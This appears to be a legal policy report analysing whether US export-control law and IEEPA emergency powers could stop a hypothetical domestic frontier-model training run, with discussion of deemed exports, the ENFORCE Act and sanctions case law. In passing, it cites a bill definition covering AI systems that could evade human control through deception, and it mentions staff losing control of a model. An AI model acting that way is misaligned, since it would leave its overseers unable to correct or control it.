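If some of the Texas company's engineers are foreign, the deemed-export rule treats explaining a controlled system to them as sending the explanation to their home countries. The company needs a licence for the conversation if it would need one to send the explanation there. BIS can therefore interfere with domestic training, but only by keeping certain foreign staff out of it.

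### What counts as a release, and to whom

Section 734.15 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes two kinds of release: a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, and somebody passing on that information in speech or writing. Demonstrations, briefings and site visits can all qualify, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

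Letting a foreign engineer work on training code easily fits the definition of a release, because engineers routinely read and edit the code. Working with model weights fits less well, even if weights count as technology. Looking at billions of numbers reveals little, and an engineer can restart a run from a checkpoint without opening the file. Giving the engineer a copy of the file would look much more like a release.

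Releasing technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian for this purpose. The State Department's rules for weapons are stricter, because they count every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. If someone's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*.

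The deemed export rule exempts naturalised citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected individuals" under immigration law, who include refugees and people with asylum. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* traces this last group to section 1324b(a)(3) of title 8 of the U.S. Code. An engineer on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, even after ten years in the country with a green-card application pending.

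The EAR also exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. Technology is published once the public can obtain it and share it without restrictions, for instance from an open website. Fundamental research is work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A foreign engineer may therefore discuss any method from a published paper. But results can become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them private, so the exclusions would not cover the Texas company's private code and checkpoints.

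These exclusions work badly as a way to restrain dangerous models. Section 734.7 keeps some encryption software and files used to make guns under control even after they are published, but it doesn't do the same for AI weights. A company is therefore subject to the rule if it keeps its weights private, but can take them outside the rule by posting them for anyone to download, which it can never reverse.

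### What a company would have to do

Suppose the Texas company has foreign engineers, and on day 60 BIS sends it an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person receives the training code or checkpoints. The company must cut off access immediately, before it has worked out who needs a licence.

A company would start by listing its employees, contractors and visitors, with the immigration status of each. For those who are not exempt, it would also need their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under a letter as broad as the one Anthropic received in June, the company would need a licence for every foreign person, but nationality may still affect whether BIS grants it.

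The company would then have to separate its systems, most obviously its code repositories and saved checkpoints, but controlled details also turn up in experiment logs, chat channels and meetings. Section 734.19 also requires a licence to hand over a password or key if the sender knows it will lead to an unlicensed release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) advises companies to review their AI integrations and internal tools. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase could show controlled code to a foreign engineer as easily as a colleague could.

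Foreign staff could still replace broken chips, run the cooling system, or maintain storage that holds only files encrypted to the EAR's standard, since access to technology encrypted that way is not a release. They could also use object code, which the rule does not cover, but this is of limited help because engineers usually run machine-learning programs directly from Python source code.

### How long a licence takes

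For everyone else, the company would have to apply to BIS for a license, and BIS can refer the application to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to give a recommendation, and disagreements go to an interagency committee, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal year 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

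An average application filed on day 60 would therefore get an answer on day 122, six days after the Texas run ends. At the 2023 speed, the answer would come on day 98. The delay alone could keep foreign engineers from working on the rest of the run, even if BIS eventually approved every application.

These averages may be a poor guide to licences for staff. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that only 30% of the companies surveyed believed BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. CSIS also found much longer waits than the official average, though its sample leaned towards semiconductor exports. But BIS can move quickly when the Commerce Secretary takes an interest, as Anthropic's case showed.

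Deemed exports have at times been a large part of the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In fiscal year 2002, BIS approved 777 licences for China, of which about 310 (40%) were for deemed exports. That figure is too old to show how many such licences BIS handles now.

### How many researchers the rule would affect

Reports about AI talent often count people born abroad, which greatly overstates the number who would need a licence. In June 2026 rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic to lead a team on the main stage of training, could not use the company's models. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that Karpathy was exempt because he had a green card.

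Visa filings are a better starting point, because they leave out permanent residents. Before sponsoring someone for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, an employer files a labour condition application. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) found that more than 80% of certified applications for new H-1B petitions at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple were for occupations connected to AI. That figure doesn't measure the share of AI researchers who hold visas. "Occupations connected to AI" is also a broad category, since 60% of the five companies' applications were for software developers.

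Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that certified H-1B applications rose at the specialist developers between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI.

Anthropic's visa filings allow a rough estimate of its foreign technical staff. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries*, which draws on Labor Department filings, lists 223 positions for "members of technical staff" and 63 for research engineers in 2025, a total of 286. The filings count positions rather than employees. The same page lists exactly 62 positions each for finance, recruiting and data science, which suggests that the company filed in blocks.

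The size of Anthropic's workforce is also uncertain. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 4,747 employees in the second quarter of 2026, about 74% of them in North America. Palazzolo's May 2026 company profile, *Anthropic*, gives a total of about 3,000. Applying the 74% share to both totals gives roughly 2,200 to 3,500 employees in North America.

If half of Anthropic's employees do technical work, which is a guess, the 286 positions equal 16% to 26% of its technical staff. The share would be lower if some positions went unfilled, and higher if it included people on other visas, such as those for extraordinary ability or recent graduates. A tenth to a third of technical staff seems a fair range, or roughly 100 to 600 people at Anthropic. The share at other developers could differ considerably.

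### Anthropic's employees in June 2026

The Commerce Department's June 12 order is the only real test of the rule on a frontier developer's staff. Anthropic described the order as covering "foreign national" employees, but the letter used the export-law term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders. The difference could determine whether a senior researcher with a green card can keep working.

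The exclusion lasted two weeks for Mythos 5, but the June 26 letter that ended it did not mention Fable 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted. For four days, until Commerce withdrew all the controls, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore work with Mythos 5 but needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

This episode is weak evidence about training, because the letter named only two finished models. But Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, the same reasoning could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. On a narrower reading, Commerce was worried only about hackers using the models.

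Rival companies took the broader possibility seriously. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told staff that the company had argued to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relayed this from a report in The Information.

### Whether losing foreign staff would stop a run

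When BIS restricted advanced chips and chipmaking technology in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports, so US companies could share that technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that officials thought the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of leaks. Public commenters warned that ending the exemption would remove experienced employees and disrupt projects. The auditors did not dispute the exemption, but they objected that BIS had no programme to check whether companies' own precautions worked.

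That disruption would fall on companies according to whom they employ, which is a problem even if an official wants the disruption in order to slow training. A developer with only American staff would lose nobody, however dangerous its model, while a more careful rival might lose a third of its engineers. Those excluded could include the safety researchers who test the checkpoints. Rozenshtein similarly warned in June that a control on weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

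Companies would also adapt, perhaps by reassigning American engineers or giving routine work to AI coding agents, which are not foreign persons. Over time, some of the excluded engineers would leave the country. EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires* reports that visa troubles have already pushed companies to hire in India and encouraged top engineers to move to Canada and Europe. Moving abroad would not let the engineers work on the Texas model, because sending them the code would be an ordinary export, but they could help a foreign competitor start another model.

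The best argument that the rule could slow or stop a training run is that a run depends on a few specialists to find out why chips fail or software stalls. Suppose a run relies on five such people, and each has a one-in-four chance of being a foreign person. The company would have about a 76% chance of losing at least one of them, but only about a 0.1% chance of losing all five. Even if half of such specialists were foreign persons, the chance of losing all five would be only about 3%. A company might lose the one engineer who understands a vital component and be stuck for a week or two. But an official could not count on that happening, and would have no legal ground to object when the company solved the problem.

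Discrimination law limits how far an employer can go beyond what export control law requires. An employer can't comply by cutting off all its staff, as Anthropic did with its customers in June. The immigration law that defines protected individuals also generally forbids employers to refuse to hire them or to dismiss them because of their citizenship status, and the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin. There is an exception for discrimination that another law requires, but a rule about who may see certain files does not require a company to employ only citizens. Engineers on temporary visas have less protection, so the company could more easily move them to other work.

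A developer that excludes a foreign specialist from controlled technology might still keep their expertise. Under section 734.18(a)(2), transferring technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export, even if the person transferring it is foreign. The specialist could therefore tell an American colleague how to repair the training run, as long as the colleague revealed nothing controlled in return, and the colleague could then restart it without a licence.

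## Controls on what US persons do

ECRA also lets the government control some of what Americans do, even if they export nothing. This is the only part of the statute that might apply to the Texas run as it stands. But it covers only activities connected with certain weapons and foreign services, so an official would have to argue that training a general AI model is such an activity.

### The activities Congress listed

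The power is in section 4812(a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. (Section 4813(a)(2), which is easy to confuse with it, only tells the Commerce Department to keep a list of threatening foreign persons and end uses.) The President must control the activities of US persons, "wherever located", relating to specific:

- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
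- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

Congress added the word "security" in December 2022. The word "foreign" appears only in the last two entries.

US persons include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone else in the United States. An engineer in Texas on a temporary visa is therefore a US person when BIS regulates the engineer's own work, even though the same engineer is a foreign person when a colleague shares controlled code.

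Section 4813(d) of the U.S. Code requires a US person to get a licence to export the listed weapons and plants, and for "other activities that may support" their design, development, production or use. Section 4813(e) lets Commerce notify a single company that it needs a licence. Section 4813(f) requires Commerce to refuse the licence if the activity would make a "material contribution" to a listed item, so the licence requirement is in effect a ban on the most dangerous activities.

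### What counts as support

BIS applies these controls through section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. The text in force in August 2026, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, limits the missile and military-intelligence controls to certain countries. But the control on chemical and biological weapons applies "in or by any country or destination worldwide".

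Support includes shipping goods between foreign countries, as well as "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed weapon. Financing, storage and repair can all qualify. Bullock and colleagues call this definition extremely broad. The control does not depend on an export. An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), put contracts, services and employment under the heading "Other activities unrelated to exports". The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in a proposed rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), that the control applies even when the assistance involves no item subject to the EAR.

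The main limit on these controls is that they depend on what a person knows. Under the EAR, people know something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, and deliberately avoiding the facts does not exempt them. A technician who repairs a fermenter at a vaccine factory does not need a licence merely because somebody could misuse it, but does need one if they know that the factory makes weapons, even if it is uncertain whether the repair will help.

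BIS can make knowledge matter less by sending an is-informed letter. The letter can require a licence for any activity that "could involve" support, whatever the company believed before. A senior official can also give the notice orally, for example by telephone, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

### The October 2022 chip rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its broadest use of this power against China's chip industry. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) notified all US persons that they needed a licence to help develop or produce certain advanced chips in China. The requirement covered work with foreign-made equipment otherwise outside the EAR.

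Chips are not on Congress's list, so BIS had to connect them to weapons. It reasoned that faster chips help engineers model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes it hard for an American to tell who will use a chip. BIS therefore required a licence "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined".

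The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that this part of the rule would produce only five extra licence applications a year, but it disrupted far more careers than that. People had little reason to apply, because BIS had said it would presume that most applications should be denied. Gordon (2022) reported in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American employees to stop research work at once, and the Dutch company ASML told its US staff to halt all contact with Chinese customers. According to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*, Yangtze Memory asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. KLA and Lam Research, two American suppliers, began to suspend their dealings with Yangtze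 Memory, and the founders of two leading Chinese equipment companies were US persons, as RSIS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, noted.

BIS has since narrowed the rule to exclude clerical work and individuals working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, including the Netherlands.

The rule is a useful precedent for a government lawyer because BIS treated a general-purpose technology as support for weapons without identifying a particular weapon. But BIS was dealing with a foreign state that already had nuclear weapons and missiles, and the Texas company has no such customer.

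The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed AI more directly in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A US person may need a licence for work that helps train a model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, but only if the person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS therefore accepts that helping to train a model can count as support, though the statement does not cover a model that an American company trains for itself.

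### Whether training relates to biological weapons

Suppose that tests on day 60 show that the unfinished model can help a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous. A government lawyer could argue as follows:

1. The company is a US person, and training is an activity.
2. A model that can help design biological weapons "may support" their design.
3. Training that model is therefore an activity "relating to specific" biological weapons.
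4. The law requires no export, foreign buyer or foreign country.
5. BIS can therefore require a licence for the rest of the run, and must refuse it if the model would contribute materially to such weapons.

Bullock and colleagues raise a similar question about whether BIS could forbid a developer to publish a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons. They mention an argument that providing access to a model may sometimes be unlawful support, and that controlling this conduct might avoid the First Amendment problems of restricting software directly. Training is a harder case for the government because training a model does not give anyone access to it.

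Premise 1 is sound, but premise 2 is much weaker because nobody is known to be designing a weapon with the model. Before the training could help anyone design one, the company would have to release the model or lose control of it, a person with bad intentions would have to use it, and any safeguards would have to fail. If "may support" covers a chain that long, it also covers university virology courses and DNA synthesis machines. On that reading, many biologists may already be breaking the law. BIS could not fix this by choosing its targets carefully, because section 4813(e) requires a licence even if BIS has sent no letter.

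BIS would reply that chipmaking equipment is also several steps away from a missile. It could add that the Texas company has test results showing what its model can do, while a university has no comparable evidence about its students. These answers are reasonable but would be far more persuasive if BIS could point to someone trying to build a weapon.

Premise 3 depends on how "relating to" and "specific" are read. "Relating to" is broad, although the Supreme Court warned in *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers* (1995) that such language would have almost no limit if judges read it as broadly as possible. "Specific" may only introduce the list, or it may mean that the activity must concern an identifiable weapon or programme. A general model would fail the stricter test because it is no more related to a particular weapon than to a particular vaccine.

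The list also weakens the government's argument. Congress named whole plants for chemical precursors separately from chemical weapons. If "relating to" chemical weapons already covered every facility that might help someone make them, Congress had little need to list those plants. Congress may have only been careful, but a plant is still much closer to a weapon than a general AI model is.

The wording gives premise 4 more support. Congress wrote "foreign" before maritime nuclear projects and military services but not before biological weapons, which a terrorist could build in the United States. Section 4811, ECRA's statement of policy, also includes keeping items from being used in "acts of terrorism", and it doesn't require the terrorists to be abroad.

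The rest of section 4811 supports the opposite reading. It describes the aim as controlling the "release of items" for dangerous uses, and on day 60 the company has released nothing. Section 4811(11) allows officials to use ECRA "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs, which include keeping American leadership in technology. Halting a leading American model would be hard to reconcile with that objective. A court probably wouldn't apply the word "all" literally, since few export controls advance every objective, but it could still conclude that Congress was mainly concerned with the spread of weapons abroad.

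Premise 5 follows if the others hold. The argument would probably fail against a general model with no users, and courts' scepticism of broad powers claimed under old statutes would make success even less likely. It should succeed against a company that trains a specialised pathogen-design model for a customer the company knows is building a weapon.

It is still the best argument under ECRA for stopping the Texas run. It relies on an aggressive reading of vague words, but an order that calls training an export would contradict the statute's definitions. Because courts review BIS's orders narrowly, the Texas company might eventually win its case but fail to get the order suspended during the 56 days left in its run.

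A valid order could also address only the dangers listed in section 4812(a)(2). Neither a model's ability to hack power stations nor signs that staff were losing control of it would justify one. ECRA mentions attacks on critical infrastructure in its policy statement, but not among the activities that section covers. Even if the order concerned biological weapons, the company might remove the relevant biology from its remaining training data and argue that the rest of the run no longer needed a licence.

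If the company rented its chips, BIS could send the letter to the cloud provider, which is also a US person performing a service, but the argument about weapons would be no easier. Applying the rule to a company because it knows a foreign military-intelligence agency is trying to steal its weights would stretch the rule too far. The company would also know that further training "may benefit" that agency, but the victim of a theft is not performing a service for the thief.

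### The smallest amendment

Congress could remove most of these doubts by adding AI to the list in section 4813(d)(2), but simply inserting "artificial intelligence models that could help design biological weapons" would be too broad. Commerce must refuse a licence for any activity that contributes materially to a listed item, and training a model always contributes materially to that model, so the insertion would amount to a ban on every model it covered.

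The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, avoided this problem. As introduced, it would have added a sentence to section 4812(a) allowing the President to control US persons' activities "relating to specific covered artificial intelligence systems". It would also have allowed Commerce to require a licence for activities that may support the "design, development, production, use" of such systems. The bill used "may" where the weapons provisions use "shall", and it kept AI systems in a separate list to which the mandatory refusal did not apply.

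The definition covered systems that could make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automate cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also covered systems that "can reasonably be expected" to gain those abilities, which would include many unfinished models. The definition did not require a foreign connection. On day 60, BIS could have told the Texas company that it needed a licence to continue and then refused to grant one. Because the licence requirement extended to development and use, the company could not have kept improving the saved checkpoints or used them for its own research.

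Supporters described a more modest use of the power. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) gave the example of requiring AI companies to run security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* described the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over exports and imposing no new restrictions itself. BIS might well have used the power that way at first, but the wording allowed much more. The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), but the bill never became law. In a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed barring US persons from advancing AI within China, which would not affect the Texas company.

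The smallest workable amendment would therefore combine the ENFORCE Act's sentence on US persons' activities, its discretionary power to require licences for development and use, and a definition of the models covered. Congress would also be wise to exempt the new power from section 4811(11), because otherwise every company ordered to stop would argue that the order damaged American leadership.

Using ECRA is attractive because BIS can already impose requirements quickly by letter, violations carry criminal penalties, and section 4813(a)(8) lets BIS demand information from companies. But Congress gave BIS much of its speed and its protection from lawsuits because export controls usually concern foreign affairs. BIS cited foreign affairs as a separate reason for skipping public comment on the 2022 chip rule. Foreign affairs are a poor reason to deny an American company ordinary court review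 of an order about what it does in its own building. Cremean finds that courts tend to defer to the officials who run export controls. Judges might defer in the same way on a purely domestic order, even though BIS has no special expertise in judging whether a training run is safe.

The amendment would also let BIS stop a training run without publishing criteria, holding a hearing or setting an end date. BIS did none of these things when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company can survive a few weeks without foreign customers more easily than an indefinite ban on developing its next model.

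## Emergency economic powers and the need for a foreign threat

If export law fails to stop the training, the President could declare a national emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most US economic sanctions. Unlike ECRA, IEEPA covers the use of property that never leaves the Texas company's building. But Congress wrote IEEPA for threats from abroad, and it covers only property in which a foreigner has some interest.

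### The two foreign tests

Sections 1701 and 1702 of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* set two conditions on the President's use of these powers. First, the President must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President may use the powers only to address that threat. Second, the main powers apply only to "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

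If a case passes both tests, the President may investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost anything that people under US jurisdiction do with the property, including acquiring, holding, transferring and using it. The President may also block the property during an investigation. Blocking leaves the owner with legal title but forbids anyone to use or move the property without a licence.

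IEEPA's power to "prohibit" the "use" of property would be enough to stop a cluster of chips from training a model. It also makes IEEPA broader than laws that regulate only transactions. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that investment controls miss open-source software because people can use it without a transaction. IEEPA covers such use if a foreigner has an interest in the property.

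The President has a separate power to confiscate property, but only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from the foreigners responsible. The President therefore could not use it to take the Texas company's own chips.

IEEPA also bars the President from regulating, directly or indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks. Congress added the exception for information in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and extended it to newer media in 1994, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) recounted.

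### American charities with foreign interests

A US organisation's property can pass the foreign-interest test even if no foreigner owns it. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most sanctions programmes, blocked the assets of two charities incorporated in the United States, accusing both of supporting terrorism.

The Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, argued that no foreigner could have an interest in its money because it was an American corporation and owned all of it. In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit agreed that the charity was a US citizen, even though two of its three directors were foreign nationals, because a company's citizenship doesn't depend on that of its directors or shareholders. The court still ruled for the government, because a foreigner can have an interest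 in property by benefiting from it. It gave the example of Osama bin Laden putting his money into an Illinois trust, with instructions to fund weapons for al-Qaeda and an American bank as the legal owner. The court looked at who could control and use the assets, and Global Relief was spending its money abroad for the benefit of non-citizens.

The Holy Land Foundation, a charity that had moved to Texas, argued that only a legally enforceable interest counted. The D.C. Circuit also rejected this argument in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (2003). The court found no limit in the words "any interest" and accepted OFAC's definition of "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". It also found ample evidence that the charity raised funds for Hamas and had received money from Hamas officials.

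Judges have deferred less to agencies since *Loper Bright* in 2024, but they would probably uphold OFAC's definition. Section 1704 expressly lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and *Loper Bright* still allows agencies to define a term when Congress has authorized them to do so.

Even so, a foreign minority investor's interest in what a Texas data centre computes is less obvious than bin Laden's interest in his own trust. The Seventh Circuit added that a foreign beneficial interest "does not automatically" justify a freeze, and one of its judges warned that the concept could be "tenuous" in some cases.

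### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under another part of IEEPA, the power to "regulate" imports. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson agreed with the result. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

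The majority relied mainly on the text of IEEPA. The law lists many specific powers, and tariffs are not among them. To "regulate" something ordinarily means to control it by rules, and the government could not name a statute in which "regulate" included a power to tax. The same phrase also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. Within the majority, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine.

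A halt order would fit the wording better than tariffs did, because prohibiting the use of property is one of the 99 combinations of verb and object that Kagan counted in the list. But the majority described the list's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and Kagan quoted a 1977 Senate report that summarised the power as one "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved". This makes an order against the Texas company harder to justify, since the company is not a foreign actor and has no foreign commerce.

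The Supreme Court ruled only on tariffs and declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports, and the government could point to those limits. But the majority also treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff as strong evidence that the power to impose one did not exist. The government would have trouble finding an earlier IEEPA order that stopped an American company from making something for itself, with its own equipment, in the United States.

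The Texas company could not count on a quick victory in court. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled. That ruling came more than ten months after the broadest tariffs were announced in April 2025, much longer than the 56 days of training the company has left.

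### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

Judges moved much faster in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps. His orders relied on an emergency declared in May 2019 over technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In September 2020 the Commerce Department listed five kinds of business dealings with TikTok that it would prohibit. Together, the prohibitions would have closed the app in the United States. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, a federal judge in Washington suspended the first prohibition on the day it was due to take effect and the others in December.

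The obstacle in the TikTok case was the exception for information, not the foreign tests, since TikTok had a Chinese parent. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that the court did not second-guess the government's security concerns in the first ruling. In December the judge found the prohibitions were an attempt to control the flow of informational materials such as pictures and films, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*.

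The government argued that it was regulating only contracts between businesses. In a parallel case brought by TikTok creators, another judge said the government's reading left out the word "indirectly", according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2021). The government also relied on a clause that removes protection from material covered by the Espionage Act. The Washington judge said TikTok users were sharing memes, not national defence information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020).

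A judge in California suspended the WeChat ban on First Amendment grounds. Goldman's *WeChat Executive Order Enjoined Because (Of Course) It’s Unconstitutional* quotes the judge's finding of "scant little evidence" that banning the app for everyone addressed the security concerns. The government could have kept WeChat off official devices instead.

An AI company could use these rulings to fight an order that cut off foreign users of a finished chatbot, because its answers are information. Bullock and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether the exception covers sending model weights abroad. The rulings would help the Texas company less, because the exception protects imports and exports of information and the company is making neither. It could invoke them only if the government justified the halt by pointing to future foreign customers. The company could then argue that the order indirectly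 controlled exports of information.

### The Texas run under both tests

| Case | Foreign threat | Foreign interest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case | Weak, because the danger arises in Texas | None, apart from a strained argument about training data |
| Foreign staff | Still weak, unless someone on the staff works for a foreign state | Wages and any company shares |
| Foreign investors | Still weak | Arguable |
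| Attempted theft | Strong | Weak |
| Rented computing | Still weak | Strong if a foreign lender has a claim on the chips |

In the standard case, the President could argue that foreign terrorists might one day use the model, but that reasoning would make any dangerous American product a foreign threat. A lawyer might also find a foreign interest in the training data, since almost any large dataset includes text whose copyright belongs to foreigners. But owning a book's copyright doesn't mean owning every copy of the book, and the same argument would give the President power over every American library.

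Employing foreign engineers slightly extends the President's power over a company under IEEPA. The act refers to foreign "nationals", so it covers green-card holders, whom the deemed-export rule exempts. A Canadian engineer has an interest in unpaid wages and perhaps in shares, but not in the chips. The President could forbid the company to pay its foreign engineers, which might make them leave but would not stop the training run.

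Foreign shareholders are a harder case. SoftBank, a Japanese group, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Shareholders do not own a company's chips, but they profit from them, and "indirect" is a broad word. The text makes no exception for investors from friendly countries. OFAC is more cautious in practice. When sanctioned people own part of a company, OFAC automatically treats the company's property as blocked only if their combined share is at least 50%.

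If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider may have foreign customers. Those customers have an interest in their own data and perhaps in the capacity they have paid for, but not in the machines running somebody else's training job. A foreign bank that has lent money against the chips does have a claim on those machines. That claim would easily pass the foreign-interest test, but it would not make the threat foreign.

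IEEPA is much easier to use when a foreign customer is doing the training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to tell the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Bullock and colleagues explain that the order relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. The same power could probably stop an American provider from continuing a run for a Chinese company, if the President tied that run to a foreign threat, but it would not reach an American customer in the same data center.

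If a foreign actor tries to steal a company's model weights, the threat is plainly foreign, but wanting to steal something does not normally give the thief the interest in it that IEEPA requires. If it did, foreign hackers could bring any American bank under IEEPA by attacking it. The government would have a better argument if a foreign agent inside the company already controlled copies of the weights, because the courts in the charity cases looked at control and did not require a legal right. Even then, the obvious target would be the thief, and the emergency declared in 2015 already lets OFAC block the property of foreign hackers.

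### Blocking a developer's property

The government's strongest legal case would combine a foreign shareholder with attempted theft. Suppose a foreign fund owns 10% of the Texas company, and a hostile state is trying to steal the weights. The President declares an emergency over foreign theft of dangerous AI. OFAC then announces that the fund has an indirect interest in the chips and blocks them while it investigates. IEEPA does not explicitly require the foreigner with the interest to be the source of the threat.

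The charity cases would help the government with procedure. OFAC froze Global Relief's assets on December 14, 2001, and did not make its final decision until October 18, 2002. A freeze of that length would easily outlast the Texas run. The Seventh Circuit said the freeze had effectively shut the charity down, but allowed the government to act without a prior hearing. The D.C. Circuit let OFAC rely on hearsay and on classified evidence that Holy Land could not see.

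OFAC could forbid only the use of the chips for training instead of freezing everything. Under a full freeze, the company would need a licence to pay its electricity bill or the guards protecting the weights.

The company would first reply that IEEPA powers must "deal with" the declared threat. The fund has nothing to do with the theft, and better security would deal with the thieves more directly. The government could answer that a halt on day 60 limits the thieves to a half-trained model. That is fair, but the same argument would apply equally to a company with no foreign shareholders, which suggests that the shareholding is a pretext.

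The company could also distinguish its case from those of the charities, whose money allegedly supported foreign organisations, because a fund with 10% of the shares cannot direct the chips to its own purposes. Most large American companies have some foreign shareholders, so if a small stake were enough, the President could control much of the economy by declaring emergencies. The Supreme Court would be unlikely to accept that after *Learning Resources*.

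Freezing a domestic organisation's assets also raises a constitutional objection. In a 2011 case about an Oregon charity, the federal appeals court for the western states held that OFAC had violated the Fourth Amendment by freezing the charity's assets without a warrant, Lawfare reported. Another federal court had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about the charity KindHearts, according to the Charity & Security Network. But some other courts have held that blocking assets is not a seizure because the government does not take possession of them, reasoning that Export Law Blog calls strained. The Oregon ruling also allowed an initial emergency freeze without a warrant, so the objection might come too late to save the training run.

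The government would probably lose in the end, but its argument is stronger than calling training an export, because IEEPA at least covers the use of property at home. The argument also depends on the foreign fund's stake in the company. If the company's American owners bought out the fund, OFAC would have to find another foreign interest.

### Declaring, renewing and ending an emergency

A President can declare an emergency in a day. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the powers to be used. The Act does not define an emergency. IEEPA also requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report immediately on why the threat comes from abroad and why the action is necessary, and to report again at least every six months. In the standard case, the foreign source of the threat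 would be hard to explain in the first report, because all the evidence would be test results from Texas.

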